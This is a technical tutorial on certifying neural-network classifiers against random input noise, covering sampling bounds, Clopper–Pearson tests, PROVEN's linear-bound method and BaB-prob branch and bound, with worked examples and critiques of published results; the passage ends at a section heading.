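# Certifying the Robustness of Neural Networks to Random Input Noise

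## What it means to be robust to random noise at one input

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a set of sensor readings, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have known since about 2013 that small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, can change the class it is assigned. Certifying robustness means proving, for a particular network and input, that this cannot happen or happens rarely. Most work on certification assumes an adversary who picks the most damaging change available. A smaller literature, which emerged around 2018, assumes that the change is random, such as noise in a camera sensor, rounding in a preprocessing step, or the rotation of an image when a car drives over a bump.

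Under random noise, it makes sense to ask how often the class changes and to accept a network if this happens rarely enough. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, argued for this standard with the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Training such a network to be perfectly robust is almost certainly infeasible, and even if one existed, proving it perfect would probably be intractable. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy the car, and it can base that decision on a bound on the probability of failure.

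### Scores, margins and two definitions

For each class k the network computes a score s(x, k) at the input x, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be the input under study and c the network's answer there. The margin against a rival class t is

g(x, t) = s(x, c) − s(x, t).

The answer at x remains c, the answer at x₀, as long as no margin is negative (a tie counts as no change). If g(x) is the smallest margin over all rivals, the answer changes exactly when g(x) < 0.

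The network is *worst-case robust* at x₀ with noise radius ε if g(x) ≥ 0 for every x within distance ε of x₀. The distance is usually the ℓ∞ norm of x − x₀, which is the largest change to any single coordinate.

*Probabilistic robustness.* Let Z be random noise of radius ε from a stated distribution. The violation probability is

p = P( g(x₀ + Z) < 0 ),

and the network is (ε, δ)-probabilistically robust at x₀ if p ≤ δ. The number δ is the tolerance. For a functional perturbation such as a rotation, the randomly rotated image takes the place of x₀ + Z, and ε becomes the range of the angle.

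The violation probability depends on both the network and the noise distribution, so a certificate is meaningless unless it specifies the distribution. The smallest margin also matters when there are more than two classes. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) and *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) both analyse one rival class at a time. Adding up the violation probabilities of the separate rivals gives an upper bound on the violation probability defined above. With ten classes and δ = 1%, it suffices that each of the nine rivals stays below 0.11%. A smaller difference is that some papers compare the noisy answer with the true class, while others compare it with the network's own answer at x₀. These reference labels are the same whenever the network classifies the clean input correctly.

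Webb and colleagues equate a violation probability of exactly zero with the classical, worst-case property. The two are equivalent if the scores are continuous and the noise has positive density throughout the ball, because any bad point then has a small neighbourhood of bad points, which the noise hits with positive probability. If the noise instead adds either +ε or −ε to each pixel, it reaches only the corners of the ball, so a violation probability of zero does not rule out bad points in the interior.

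A small example shows how far apart the definitions can lie. Take two classes, 100 input coordinates and the margin

g(x₀ + z) = 5 + z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀,

with ε = 0.1. An adversary who lowers every coordinate by 0.1 brings the margin down by 10, to −5, so the network is not worst-case robust at this radius. (It would be at any radius up to 0.05.) Now draw each zᵢ independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The sum has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and the answer changes only if the sum falls below −5, more than eight standard deviations from its mean. The probability is about 10⁻¹⁹. Bad inputs exist, but reaching one requires that the coordinates nearly all conspire in the same direction.

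Trained networks behave similarly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, tested a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the attack suite AutoAttack made the network misclassify every image it had originally classified correctly. Uniform noise of the same radius left the answer unchanged 97.21% of the time, but this average over images can hide a few with very high violation probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, assessed each image separately for another ordinarily trained ResNet-18 that had zero accuracy under attack. At radius 0.03, 89.82% of the correctly classified images met a tolerance of 1%. Larger noise was more harmful, and at radius 0.12 the average probability of keeping the right label fell to 47.07%. All of these figures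 are estimates from sampling and carry no guarantee.

The definitions can rank two networks in opposite orders. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) sketches two classifiers around one input. One has the better worst-case radius because its nearest misclassified point is farther away, but it also has the worse violation probability because it misclassifies most of the surrounding ball.

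Both properties are local because they concern a single input x₀ and imply nothing about other inputs. Global versions exist. In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues draw two inputs at random from a model of the data and require that, when the two are close, the outputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs with high probability. Randomized smoothing, a well-known defence, uses random perturbations to answer a worst-case question, as Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*. It replaces the network with an average of its predictions over noisy copies of the input, and certifies a radius within which no perturbation changes the averaged answer.

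### The tolerance and the error rate

Methods that bound p from the network's weights involve only the probability over the noise. Methods that draw samples also involve the probability of drawing a misleading sample. The samples may include none of the noise that changes the network's answer, and the method then certifies a network it should have rejected. A sampling method is sound with error rate α, or confidence 1 − α, if, for every network with p > δ, it issues a certificate with probability at most α.

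The tolerance δ is the largest fraction of random noise draws that may change the network's answer. The error rate α describes the procedure that produced the certificate. Among many runs on networks that violate the tolerance, at most a fraction α end in a certificate. More samples can lower α but not p, which is fixed for a given network, input and noise distribution. Because p is fixed, 1 − α is not the probability that a particular certified network is robust. An analyst who tests 500 images at α = 10⁻⁴ should expect at most 0.05 false certificates in total.

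The terminology in the literature makes this distinction unnecessarily hard to see. Weng and colleagues report results "with at least a 99.99% confidence", meaning a probability over the noise, which corresponds to δ = 10⁻⁴ in the notation used here. Their method estimates nothing from samples, so it has no α. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) writes ε for the tolerance and calls ε = 10⁻¹⁰ a "high confidence" level. Its δ = 0.9 is a constant inside the bound and corresponds to neither the δ nor the α used here.

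*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) defines a network as robust if its violation probability is below a tolerance τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate. Taken literally, this is odd because the violation probability of a fixed network at a fixed input is not random. The outer probability is meaningful only when samples are drawn, so the definition makes sense as a description of what the paper's algorithm guarantees.

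| Source | Noise radius ε | Tolerance δ | Error rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues (PROVEN) | ε | 1 − γ_L, with γ_L as the "confidence" | none |
| Anderson and Sojoudi | α | ε | δ |
| Pautov and colleagues (CC-Cert) | range of the transformation | ε | a formula without a letter |
| Baluta and colleagues (PROVERO) | ε | θ + η | δ |
| Zhang and colleagues (PRoA) | range of the transformation | τ | δ |

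In PROVERO, the tool of Baluta and colleagues, the user sets a threshold θ and a gap η. The tool may return "Yes" when p lies between θ and θ + η, so a "Yes" certifies the tolerance θ + η.

### Hoeffding's inequality and its two uses

Several of the methods rest on one result. Let W₁, …, Wₙ be independent random quantities, with Wᵢ always between aᵢ and bᵢ, and let W be their sum. Hoeffding's inequality states that for any u > 0

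P( W − E[W] ≥ u ) ≤ exp( −2u² / Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ)² ).

The same bound holds for deviations below the mean. The inequality needs independence and the ranges, and nothing else about the distributions.

One use sums over the coordinates of the input. Suppose the margin is a linear function with weights Aᵢ and value m at x₀, and suppose the noise coordinates are independent, with mean zero, and lie between −ε and ε. The i-th term then has a range of width 2ε|Aᵢ|, and the inequality gives

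p ≤ exp( −m² / (2ε² Σᵢ Aᵢ²) ).

In the example above, m = 5, ε = 0.1 and the squared weights sum to 100, so the bound is exp(−12.5), or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is small enough to certify a tolerance of one in 100,000, but it is about thirteen orders of magnitude above the true value because the inequality uses no property of uniform noise except its range. The calculation requires no samples, and the result holds with certainty. Weng and colleagues apply the inequality to deep networks using linear bounds on the margin.

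The other use sums over samples. Draw the noise n times and let Wⱼ be 1 if the j-th draw changes the answer and 0 if it does not. The average of the Wⱼ is the observed failure rate p̂, and its mean is p. Hoeffding's inequality, with an error rate of α, gives

p ≤ p̂ + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ).

Here n is the number of draws, the network can be any function, and the statement may fail with probability α. The analyst must choose n in advance. In PRoA, Zhang and colleagues use a two-sided version, with 2/α in place of 1/α, and then replace it with a form that lets the analyst choose the sample size during sampling.

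Because of the square root, this method needs many draws. Even if no draw changes the answer, a certificate requires n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²). That is 4,606 draws with δ = 5% and α = 10⁻¹⁰, a setting that Zhang and colleagues use in their experiments, and 46,052 with δ = 1% and α = 10⁻⁴. Using a closely related bound, Baluta and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 10.1%, at an error rate of 1%, would take over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours of GPU time on a 152-layer network.

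### The exact binomial test

Most of that cost is avoidable. If the draws are independent, the number K of draws that change the answer follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p, and one can compute with that distribution directly. This is the method of Clopper and Pearson, from 1934. After k failures in n draws, the upper limit on the violation probability is the value q at which a count of k or fewer has probability exactly α:

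P( Bin(n, q) ≤ k ) = α.

The test certifies the tolerance δ when q ≤ δ, which is the same as requiring P( Bin(n, δ) ≤ k ) ≤ α.

To see why the test is sound, let k* be the largest failure count that still earns a certificate, and suppose that p > δ. A higher failure probability makes low counts less likely, so the chance of seeing k* or fewer failures is smaller than at p = δ, where it is at most α. This argument uses no approximation and holds for every n and p. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the mirror-image proof for a lower limit and notes that the limit is conservative because counts are whole numbers. The bound also does not depend on the classifier. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) states it for any function and any set of labels, given independent samples.

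Using an exact interval matters most when failures are rare, which is the case of interest here. *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that approximate intervals cover the true value far less often than they should when it is near 0 or 1. For example, if no failures are observed, then p̂ = 0 and the textbook normal interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), shrinks to the single point zero, so one draw without a failure would "certify" any tolerance.

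With no failures the exact test takes a very simple form. The probability of n clean draws at failure rate δ is (1 − δ)ⁿ, so the test certifies δ once

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α, that is, n ≥ ln(1/α) / ln(1/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 5% and α = 10⁻¹⁰ this is 449 draws, about a tenth of what Hoeffding's inequality requires. For δ = 1% and α = 10⁻⁴ it is 917, about a fiftieth. To allow for one failure in the second case, an analyst must plan for 1,171 draws from the start. Drawing 917, finding a failure and then continuing under the same rule would push the error rate above α.

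For small δ, the required number of clean draws is close to ln(1/α)/δ. Raising the confidence by reducing α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies this number by only 2.5, but each tenfold reduction in the tolerance δ multiplies it by ten. With α = 10⁻⁴, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ takes 92,099 clean draws, and a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 92 billion. Webb and colleagues judged direct sampling infeasible for most verification problems for this reason and turned to methods for rare events.

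### The fewest draws a black-box method can need

A black-box method can use the network's outputs but not its weights. No such method can improve on the counts above without assumptions about the network. The proof compares two networks that the method will probably fail to tell apart.

Suppose a method uses n draws, has an error rate of at most α for every network, and always certifies a network whose answer never changes. Let A be a network whose answer never changes. Choose a number δ′ slightly larger than δ, and a region R of the ball where the noise lands with probability δ′. Let network B produce the same scores as A outside R but give a rival class the highest score inside R. The violation probability of B is δ′, so any certificate for B at tolerance δ is false.

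Now run the method on B. With probability (1 − δ′)ⁿ all n draws miss R. The outputs are then identical to those of A, down to the last decimal of every score, and the method issues a certificate as it would for A. Soundness therefore requires (1 − δ′)ⁿ ≤ α. This holds for every δ′ above δ, however close, and so

(1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ α.

The Clopper–Pearson test certifies after n clean draws under exactly this condition. So 449 and 917 are the minimum numbers of draws for any black-box method that makes no assumptions, and the simplest test attains them.

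Three changes to the method would do little to reduce the number of queries it needs. First, it could choose its query points deliberately instead of drawing them from the noise distribution. If the noise is not concentrated on a few points, we can divide the ball into many cells of equal probability and let R be a random selection of them with total probability δ′. Whatever n points the method queries, they all miss R with probability close to (1 − δ′)ⁿ or higher, so at least one fixed choice of R defeats the method about that often. Second, the method could stop early when the evidence looks good. The average number of draws it makes on network A must still satisfy the same inequality, because (1 − δ)ⁿ is a convex function of n. Third, the method could certify flawless networks only half of the time, which would save 13 draws out of 449.

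Knowing that the network is continuous does not help either, since B can switch from right to wrong answers across a very thin layer at the edge of R. A limit on how steeply the scores can change would help, as would access to the weights, from which such a limit can be derived.

Pautov and colleagues report that CC-Cert gives better bounds than the Clopper–Pearson test from fewer samples. They attribute the gain to the extra information CC-Cert uses, since it measures how far each perturbation moves the network's output, while the Clopper–Pearson test records only whether the label changed. But the outputs of networks A and B move by exactly the same amounts everywhere outside R, so by the same argument, this extra information cannot by itself produce a valid certificate from fewer than the minimum number of draws. CC-Cert also assumes something about how those movements are distributed,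 and any saving below the minimum has to come from that assumption.

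## How PROVEN turns linear output bounds into a failure probability

PROVEN uses the network's weights and draws no samples, so the minimum number of draws in the previous section does not apply to it. It replaces the margin with a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin within the noise radius. This function comes from three methods for worst-case robustness: Fast-Lin, CROWN and CNN-Cert. PROVEN then bounds the probability that random noise pushes the function below zero, which is easy because a linear function of random noise is a weighted sum.

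### Enclosing the margin between two linear functions

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a nonlinear activation function. The most common is the ReLU, σ(y) = max(y, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The margin would be linear without activations, and a formula would give its minimum over the ball, but activations make the problem hard even to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest answer-changing perturbation in the ℓ1 norm to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

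Their method, Fast-Lin, settles for a bound. Suppose that the sum y entering a neuron stays between l and u while the input ranges over the ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns y, and if u ≤ 0, it returns zero, so in both cases it is already linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is uncertain, and Fast-Lin encloses it between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · y ≤ σ(y) ≤ u/(u − l) · (y − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the interval, and the lower line passes through the origin.

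*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the two slopes differ. Its lower line has slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. CROWN also covers the S-shaped activations tanh, sigmoid and arctan. These curves are concave for positive inputs, so the chord between the endpoints lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. For negative inputs the roles reverse. If the interval contains zero, the upper line starts at the curve's left endpoint and touches the curve at a point on the positive side, found by binary search. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve on the negative side.

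The rest is substitution, starting from the output. The last layer expresses the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons, with the weights of the rival class subtracted from those of the original class. To get a lower bound, replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the step back to the input gives

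g(x, t) ≥ A·x + d for every x within the radius,

where A is a vector with one weight per input coordinate and d is a constant. Swapping the lines gives an upper bound of the same form. The ranges l and u come from the same procedure, which treats each neuron in turn as the output of a smaller network. For m layers of n neurons the cost grows as m²n³. CROWN needed about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

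*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended the substitution to convolutional networks. Max-pooling layers get their own pair of linear bounds, but batch normalization needs none because after training it only rescales and shifts its input. CNN-Cert obtains the same radii as CROWN when both use the same lines, but it exploits the structure of convolutions and ran 2.5 to 11.4 times faster.

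A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows what the lines cost. Let x₀ = 0 and ε = 1, so that the noise coordinates z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons receive y₁ = z₁ + z₂ + 1 and y₂ = z₁ − z₂ + 1, and the margin is

g = 2 + σ(y₂) − σ(y₁).

Both sums range from −1 to 3, so both neurons are uncertain. CROWN replaces σ(y₂) with its lower line, y₂, and σ(y₁) with its upper line, ¾(y₁ + 1). This gives

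g ≥ 2 + y₂ − ¾(y₁ + 1) = 1.5 + 0.25z₁ − 1.75z₂.

The right-hand side falls to −0.5 at z₁ = −1, z₂ = 1, so CROWN cannot certify the network, although the true margin never drops below zero. Fast-Lin's lines give 1.25 − 1.5z₂, whose minimum is −0.25, so CROWN's choice of slope gives a looser bound here. It usually helps, though, and on two large ReLU networks it raised the average certified radius by 19% to 26%.

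For general A and d, let μ = A·x₀ + d be the value of the linear lower bound at the clean input. We can call it the central margin. It is at most the true margin at x₀, and usually smaller, as in the example, where it is 1.5 and the true margin is 2. Noise of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm can lower the linear function by at most ε‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the network is worst-case robust against the rival t if

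μ ≥ ε‖A‖₁.

The lines depend on l and u, which depend on ε, so A and μ change with the radius. All three methods therefore find the largest certified radius by bisection, recomputing the lines at each step.

### PROVEN's theorem and its two closed forms

The theorem of Weng and colleagues uses the same linear bounds with a random input X = x₀ + Z. Suppose that X always lies within the radius. Whenever the margin is negative, the linear lower bound is negative too, and so

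p ≤ P( A·X + d < 0 ).

The upper linear bound gives a lower limit on p in the same way. Here p is the violation probability for one rival class.

In the small example with uniform noise, CROWN's linear function is negative with probability 1/14 (7.1%) and Fast-Lin's with probability 1/12 (8.3%). The true probability of failure is zero, so CROWN's estimate is closer, even though its lines gave the worse minimum. The best lines for a worst-case certificate may therefore not be the best for a probabilistic one. PROVEN takes its lines unchanged from the worst-case methods.

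We still need to compute the distribution of a weighted sum of the noise coordinates. If the coordinates are independent and few, we can convolve their densities to get the exact distribution. Images have too many coordinates for this, so PROVEN uses closed-form expressions instead.

*Independent bounded noise.* If the coordinates of Z are independent, symmetric about zero and between −ε and ε, the Hoeffding bound of the previous section carries over for μ ≥ 0, with μ in place of m:

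p ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²) ),

where ‖A‖₂ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If μ < 0, the bound is the trivial p ≤ 1.

*Gaussian noise.* If Z is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, then A·X + d is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² = AΣAᵀ. The probability that it is negative is

½ − ½ erf( μ / (σ√2) ),

where erf is the error function. This formula is exact for the linear function, and the coordinates may be correlated. Whether it also bounds p is less clear, because Gaussian noise can leave the ball.

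The first form's symmetry condition can be weakened to a mean of zero. The proof uses symmetry only to turn the lower tail of the sum into an upper tail, and Hoeffding's inequality already covers both tails. This immediately gives the extension to non-symmetric noise that the paper leaves to future work. The paper also claims in a remark that the bound extends to correlated noise as long as the weighted sum stays symmetric, but this is false because the bound can fail without independence. Suppose a single coin flip sets every coordinate to +ε or every coordinate to −ε. With positive weights, the sum is then ε‖A‖₁ or −ε‖A‖₁, each with probability one half. The sum is symmetric, but half of all draws are as bad as the worst case.

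### All rival classes at once

To cover every rival class, the separate bounds must again add up to at most δ. With ten classes, an even split allows at most δ/9 for each of the nine rivals.

This costs little, because the tolerance enters the radius only through the square root of a logarithm. Solving Hoeffding's bound for the central margin gives the condition

μ ≥ ε‖A‖₂ · √(2 ln(1/δ)).

The last factor is 4.29 at δ = 10⁻⁴ and 4.78 at δ/9, so for fixed lines the correction shrinks the radius by 10%. With 200 classes, it shrinks the radius by 20%. Splitting δ evenly among the rivals is also wasteful, because a rival that the worst-case condition already excludes contributes nothing to the sum, and one with a large central margin contributes almost nothing. The radii that Weng and colleagues report do not include this correction. A worst-case certificate does not need it, because it holds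 for all rivals at the smallest of their separate radii.

### Why random noise costs less than the worst case

Certifying a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ under random noise requires a central margin of 4.29ε‖A‖₂, compared with ε‖A‖₁ for worst-case noise. The gain from assuming random noise depends on how evenly the weight in A is spread over the input.

Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Suppose that every weight equals 0.05, the central margin is 1, and the lines do not change with ε. The absolute weights then sum to 39.2, so the worst-case radius is 1/39.2, or about 0.0255. The Euclidean norm of the weights is 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, so PROVEN certifies a radius of 1/(4.29 × 1.4), or about 0.166, which is 6.5 times the worst-case radius. The radius is larger because most of the independent changes cancel, as in the earlier example with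 100 coordinates.

No other weights on 784 pixels give a larger gain, because the sum of n absolute weights is at most √n times their Euclidean norm, with equality when all the weights have the same absolute value. For fixed lines, the gain therefore cannot exceed √n/4.29. This limit is below 1 for inputs with 18 or fewer coordinates, so Hoeffding's bound at this tolerance never improves on the worst case for them.

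If all the weight is on one pixel, with A = (1, 0, …, 0) and μ = 1, both norms equal 1. The worst-case radius is 1, while Hoeffding's bound certifies a radius of only 0.23, so the worst-case certificate, which implies p = 0, is the better choice. A sharper inequality would not help, because with uniform noise on one pixel, the failure probability exceeds the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ once the radius passes 1.0002. No other pixels are there to cancel the noise.

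How loose Hoeffding's bound is depends on the noise. For 784 equal weights and noise that is always +ε or −ε, a normal approximation puts the true factor near 3.72 instead of 4.29, so the bound is nearly tight. Uniform noise has a smaller variance, which lowers the factor to about 2.15. The true radius in the example is then about 0.33, twice what PROVEN certifies.

### The certified radii

Weng and colleagues searched for the largest ε that satisfies Hoeffding's bound on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (small colour photographs in 200 classes). Their weakest guarantee, "5%", is a tolerance of δ = 0.95, which permits the answer to change in up to 95% of draws. Pixel values span a range of 1. In the table, 3×[20] means three layers of 20 neurons each.

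| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at δ = 10⁻⁴ | Radius at δ = 0.95 | Gain at δ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3×[20], ReLU | 0.02236 | 0.03828 | 0.04009 | 1.7 |
| MNIST 4×[1024], ReLU | 0.00962 | 0.01288 | 0.01295 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 7×[1024], ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 1.1 |
| MNIST 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 3.5 |
| MNIST residual network, 3 blocks | 0.01751 | 0.01827 | 0.01881 | 1.0 |
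| TinyImageNet 7-layer convolutional | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.07370 | 1.0 |

The worst-case radii come from CROWN for the fully connected networks and from CNN-Cert for the convolutional ones. Each figure is an average over 10 images for the fully connected networks and 100 for the convolutional ones. The gain is stable even with only ten images. Across 100 redrawn sets of ten for a three-layer MNIST network, the average gain was 44.75%, with a standard deviation of 1.12 percentage points. PROVEN also adds little computation, since it only repeats the bisection on ε with a different condition.

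The paper describes the experiment's noise as bounded by the *worst-case* radius, but such noise can never change the network's answer, so every certificate would be trivial. The figures make sense only if the noise radius is the ε in the table. The TinyImageNet radius is surprisingly large. It is about 240 times the average radius of 0.0003 that Boopathy and colleagues certified with the same kind of bounds on a seven-layer TinyImageNet network, so the two papers probably tested very different networks.

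### Why a weaker guarantee barely enlarges the radius

In five of the six rows, relaxing the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 0.95 enlarges the radius by less than 5%. The factor √(2 ln(1/δ)) falls from 4.29 to 0.32, so the radius would grow far more, 13-fold, if A and μ stayed fixed.

The linear bounds depend on ε. A larger ε widens the range from l to u at every neuron. More neurons become uncertain, the gap between the two lines of each uncertain neuron grows, and the ranges in the next layer widen further. This lowers the central margin μ, even though the network's real margin at x₀ does not depend on ε. When ε is large enough, μ is negative and Hoeffding's bound gives no certificate at any tolerance.

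The Gaussian results show this most directly. At a tolerance of 50%, the Gaussian formula requires only μ ≥ 0 and no longer depends on the size of the noise. For a three-layer convolutional MNIST network with ReLUs, the average radius is 0.0682 at δ = 10⁻⁴ and 0.0705 at δ = 0.5. Increasing the radius by only 3% therefore brings the linear lower bound to zero at the clean input, even though the network classifies that input correctly. At that radius, a better probability inequality could not restore the certificate.

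Exact worst-case radii support the same conclusion. For MNIST networks of size 3×[20], the Fast-Lin paper by Weng and colleagues reports an average radius of 0.068, computed with Reluplex, an exact but very slow solver. Noise below an image's exact radius cannot move it to the chosen rival class, so p is zero there. PROVEN certifies an average radius of only 0.040, even when the allowed failure probability is 95%. The two averages come from different samples of test images, but sampling variation is unlikely to explain why the exact average is 70% larger.

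The gain also depends heavily on the lines used. With the same noise and inequality, replacing CROWN's lines with Fast-Lin's parallel lines reduces PROVEN's improvement over the worst-case radius from 71% to 27% for the 3×[20] network, and from 34% to 2% for the 4×[1024] network. For MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the gain falls from 76% with two layers to 47% with three and 34% with four. Weng and colleagues hypothesize that this decline comes from looser linear bounds, and also suggest that the variance grows with depth.

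The two-layer arctan network is the exception in the table because its radius grows by 76% when the tolerance is relaxed. The noise term therefore matters as well as the linear bounds for this network, and an inequality sharper than Hoeffding's could certify a larger radius.

PROVEN is therefore sound for independent bounded noise but not complete, as Wang and Tsiotras (2025) also note in *BaB-prob*. In their tests on fully connected MNIST networks, it settled between 7% and 70% of the cases. A certificate may fail only because the linear bounds are loose. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls such failures false alarms. Worst-case verification usually addresses them by splitting the problem into smaller ones with tighter bounds.

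### Gaussian noise that leaves the ball

The linear bounds hold only within the radius, but Gaussian noise is unbounded and can fall outside it. The published proof does not address this. It assumes that one function is larger than another *everywhere*, then applies the result to the margin and its linear lower bound, even though the margin is the larger of the two only inside the ball.

Weng and colleagues recognise that the inputs have to lie in the ball and propose a three-sigma rule, which limits the variance so that 99.7% of the density lies inside. Even if this holds for the whole image, 0.3% of the noise escapes, 30 times the tolerance of 10⁻⁴ that the certificates state. In the experiments the rule is weaker still, because it limits the standard deviation of each pixel separately to a third of the radius. One pixel then stays inside with probability 0.9973. All 784 independent pixels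 of an MNIST image stay inside with probability

0.9973⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 0.12.

So in 88% of draws, at least one pixel leaves the ball and the linear bounds no longer apply. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the probability that they all stay inside the ball is about 0.02%.

With the three-sigma rule, the Gaussian form of PROVEN is not sound, because it can issue a false certificate. A simple counterexample can be built from any network that PROVEN certifies for Gaussian noise. For each pixel i, the counterexample adds two hidden neurons, σ(zᵢ − ε) and σ(−zᵢ − ε), where zᵢ is the change to that pixel, and subtracts K times their outputs from the margin. Inside the ball, the new neurons' inputs are at most zero, so they output zero and the linear bounds do not change. The Gaussian formula therefore returns the same probability as before, say 10⁻⁴. Outside the ball, the new neurons lower the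 margin steeply, and for large K the network's answer changes in nearly 88% of noise draws. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but a sound method has to allow for it.

The repair is to count every escape as a failure. If the margin is negative, then either the linear lower bound is negative or the input has left the ball, and so

p ≤ P( A·X + d < 0 ) + P( X outside the ball ).

With the three-sigma rule on MNIST, the second term is 0.88 and the bound is useless. A radius of k standard deviations makes that term small if k is large enough. By the union bound, even if the pixels are correlated, the probability that at least one of n pixels falls outside this radius is at most 2nΦ(−k), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For MNIST (n = 784), k = 5.3 brings this probability down to at most 9 × 10⁻⁵. CIFAR-10 needs k = 5.53 to get below 10⁻⁴, so larger images need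 only a slightly larger k. For unbounded noise, Wang and Tsiotras similarly replace the ball with a region that contains the input with a chosen high probability.

The published radii remain usable with less noise. As with the bounded noise, the paper ties the standard deviation to the worst-case radius, but its numbers fit a standard deviation of ε/3, where ε is the certified radius. The Gaussian formula then requires μ ≥ 1.24ε‖A‖₂ at δ = 10⁻⁴. In Hoeffding's bound, the factor 1.24 is replaced by 1.67 at δ = 0.25 and 1.18 at δ = 0.5, so the Gaussian radius should lie between the two Hoeffding radii, closer to the one for δ = 0.5. The radii for the two-layer arctan network follow this pattern: 0.189 for Hoeffding at δ = 0.25, 0.201 for the Gaussian formula, and 0.203 for Hoeffding at δ = 0.5.

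An analyst can therefore keep the radius of 0.201 and reduce the standard deviation by 43%, from 0.201/3 = 0.067 to 0.201/5.3 = 0.038. The first term of the repaired bound then drops below 10⁻¹⁰, and the total stays under 10⁻⁴ for one rival class. The reported 5.4-fold gain over worst-case certification does not change, because worst-case certification has to exclude escapes in the same way. Its radius of 0.037 covers Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.007.

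These gains are not comparable with those for bounded noise. The largest is 7.0, for an adversarially trained tanh network on MNIST, while the same network's gain under Hoeffding's bound is 2.9. Much of the difference arises because noise with a standard deviation of ε/3 is milder than the worst noise Hoeffding's bound allows for, in which every pixel moves by the full ε.

Clipping the noise at ±ε avoids the problem. Clipped Gaussian noise with independent pixels is symmetric and bounded, so the Hoeffding form applies directly, with a factor of 4.29 instead of 1.24. The certificate then covers only the clipped noise.

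## How BaB-prob tightens the bound by splitting neurons

BaB-prob, the verifier of Wang and Tsiotras, reduces the looseness that PROVEN's lines introduce at uncertain neurons. It splits such a neuron into two cases, according to whether the sum y entering it is negative. The neuron is linear in each case and needs no lines, so the bounds on the margin usually tighten. Every noise draw belongs to exactly one case, so the violation probability is the sum of the probabilities of a violation with y negative and a violation with y nonnegative. If the bounds on this sum are still too loose to give an answer, BaB-prob splits another neuron. Dividing a problem and bounding its parts is called branch and bound, and the leading worst-case verifiers also use it.

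### A network with two uncertain neurons

Take the two-neuron network of the previous section and lower the constant in its margin from 2 to 1.5:

g = 1.5 + σ(y₂) − σ(y₁), with y₁ = z₁ + z₂ + 1 and y₂ = z₁ − z₂ + 1.

The noise coordinates z₁ and z₂ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the user accepts a tolerance of δ = 10%. As before, both neurons are uncertain.

*No split.* CROWN's lines give

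1 + 0.25z₁ − 1.75z₂ ≤ g ≤ 2 − 0.25z₁ − 1.75z₂.

The lower function is negative with probability 3/14, and the upper function is negative with probability zero. The violation probability p therefore lies between 0 and 21.4%, a range too wide to determine whether p exceeds 10%.

Splitting on y₁ gives two cases. If y₁ < 0, then σ(y₁) = 0 and the lower bound becomes 2.5 + z₁ − z₂, which is at least 0.5, so no draw in this case changes the answer. If y₁ ≥ 0, then σ(y₁) = y₁ and the lower bound becomes 1.5 − 2z₂. This bound is negative only when z₂ > 0.75, which happens in one draw out of eight, so p is at most 12.5%, which is still too high.

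*Split on y₂ as well.* Only the case y₁ ≥ 0 needs this. With y₂ ≥ 0 the margin is exactly 1.5 − 2z₂, and the probability that a draw falls in this case and changes the answer is 9/128. With y₂ < 0 the margin is 0.5 − z₁ − z₂, and the probability is 2/128. The total is

p = 11/128 ≈ 8.6%,

and the network is certified. No lines remain, so this is the exact violation probability.

### Cases whose borders are curved

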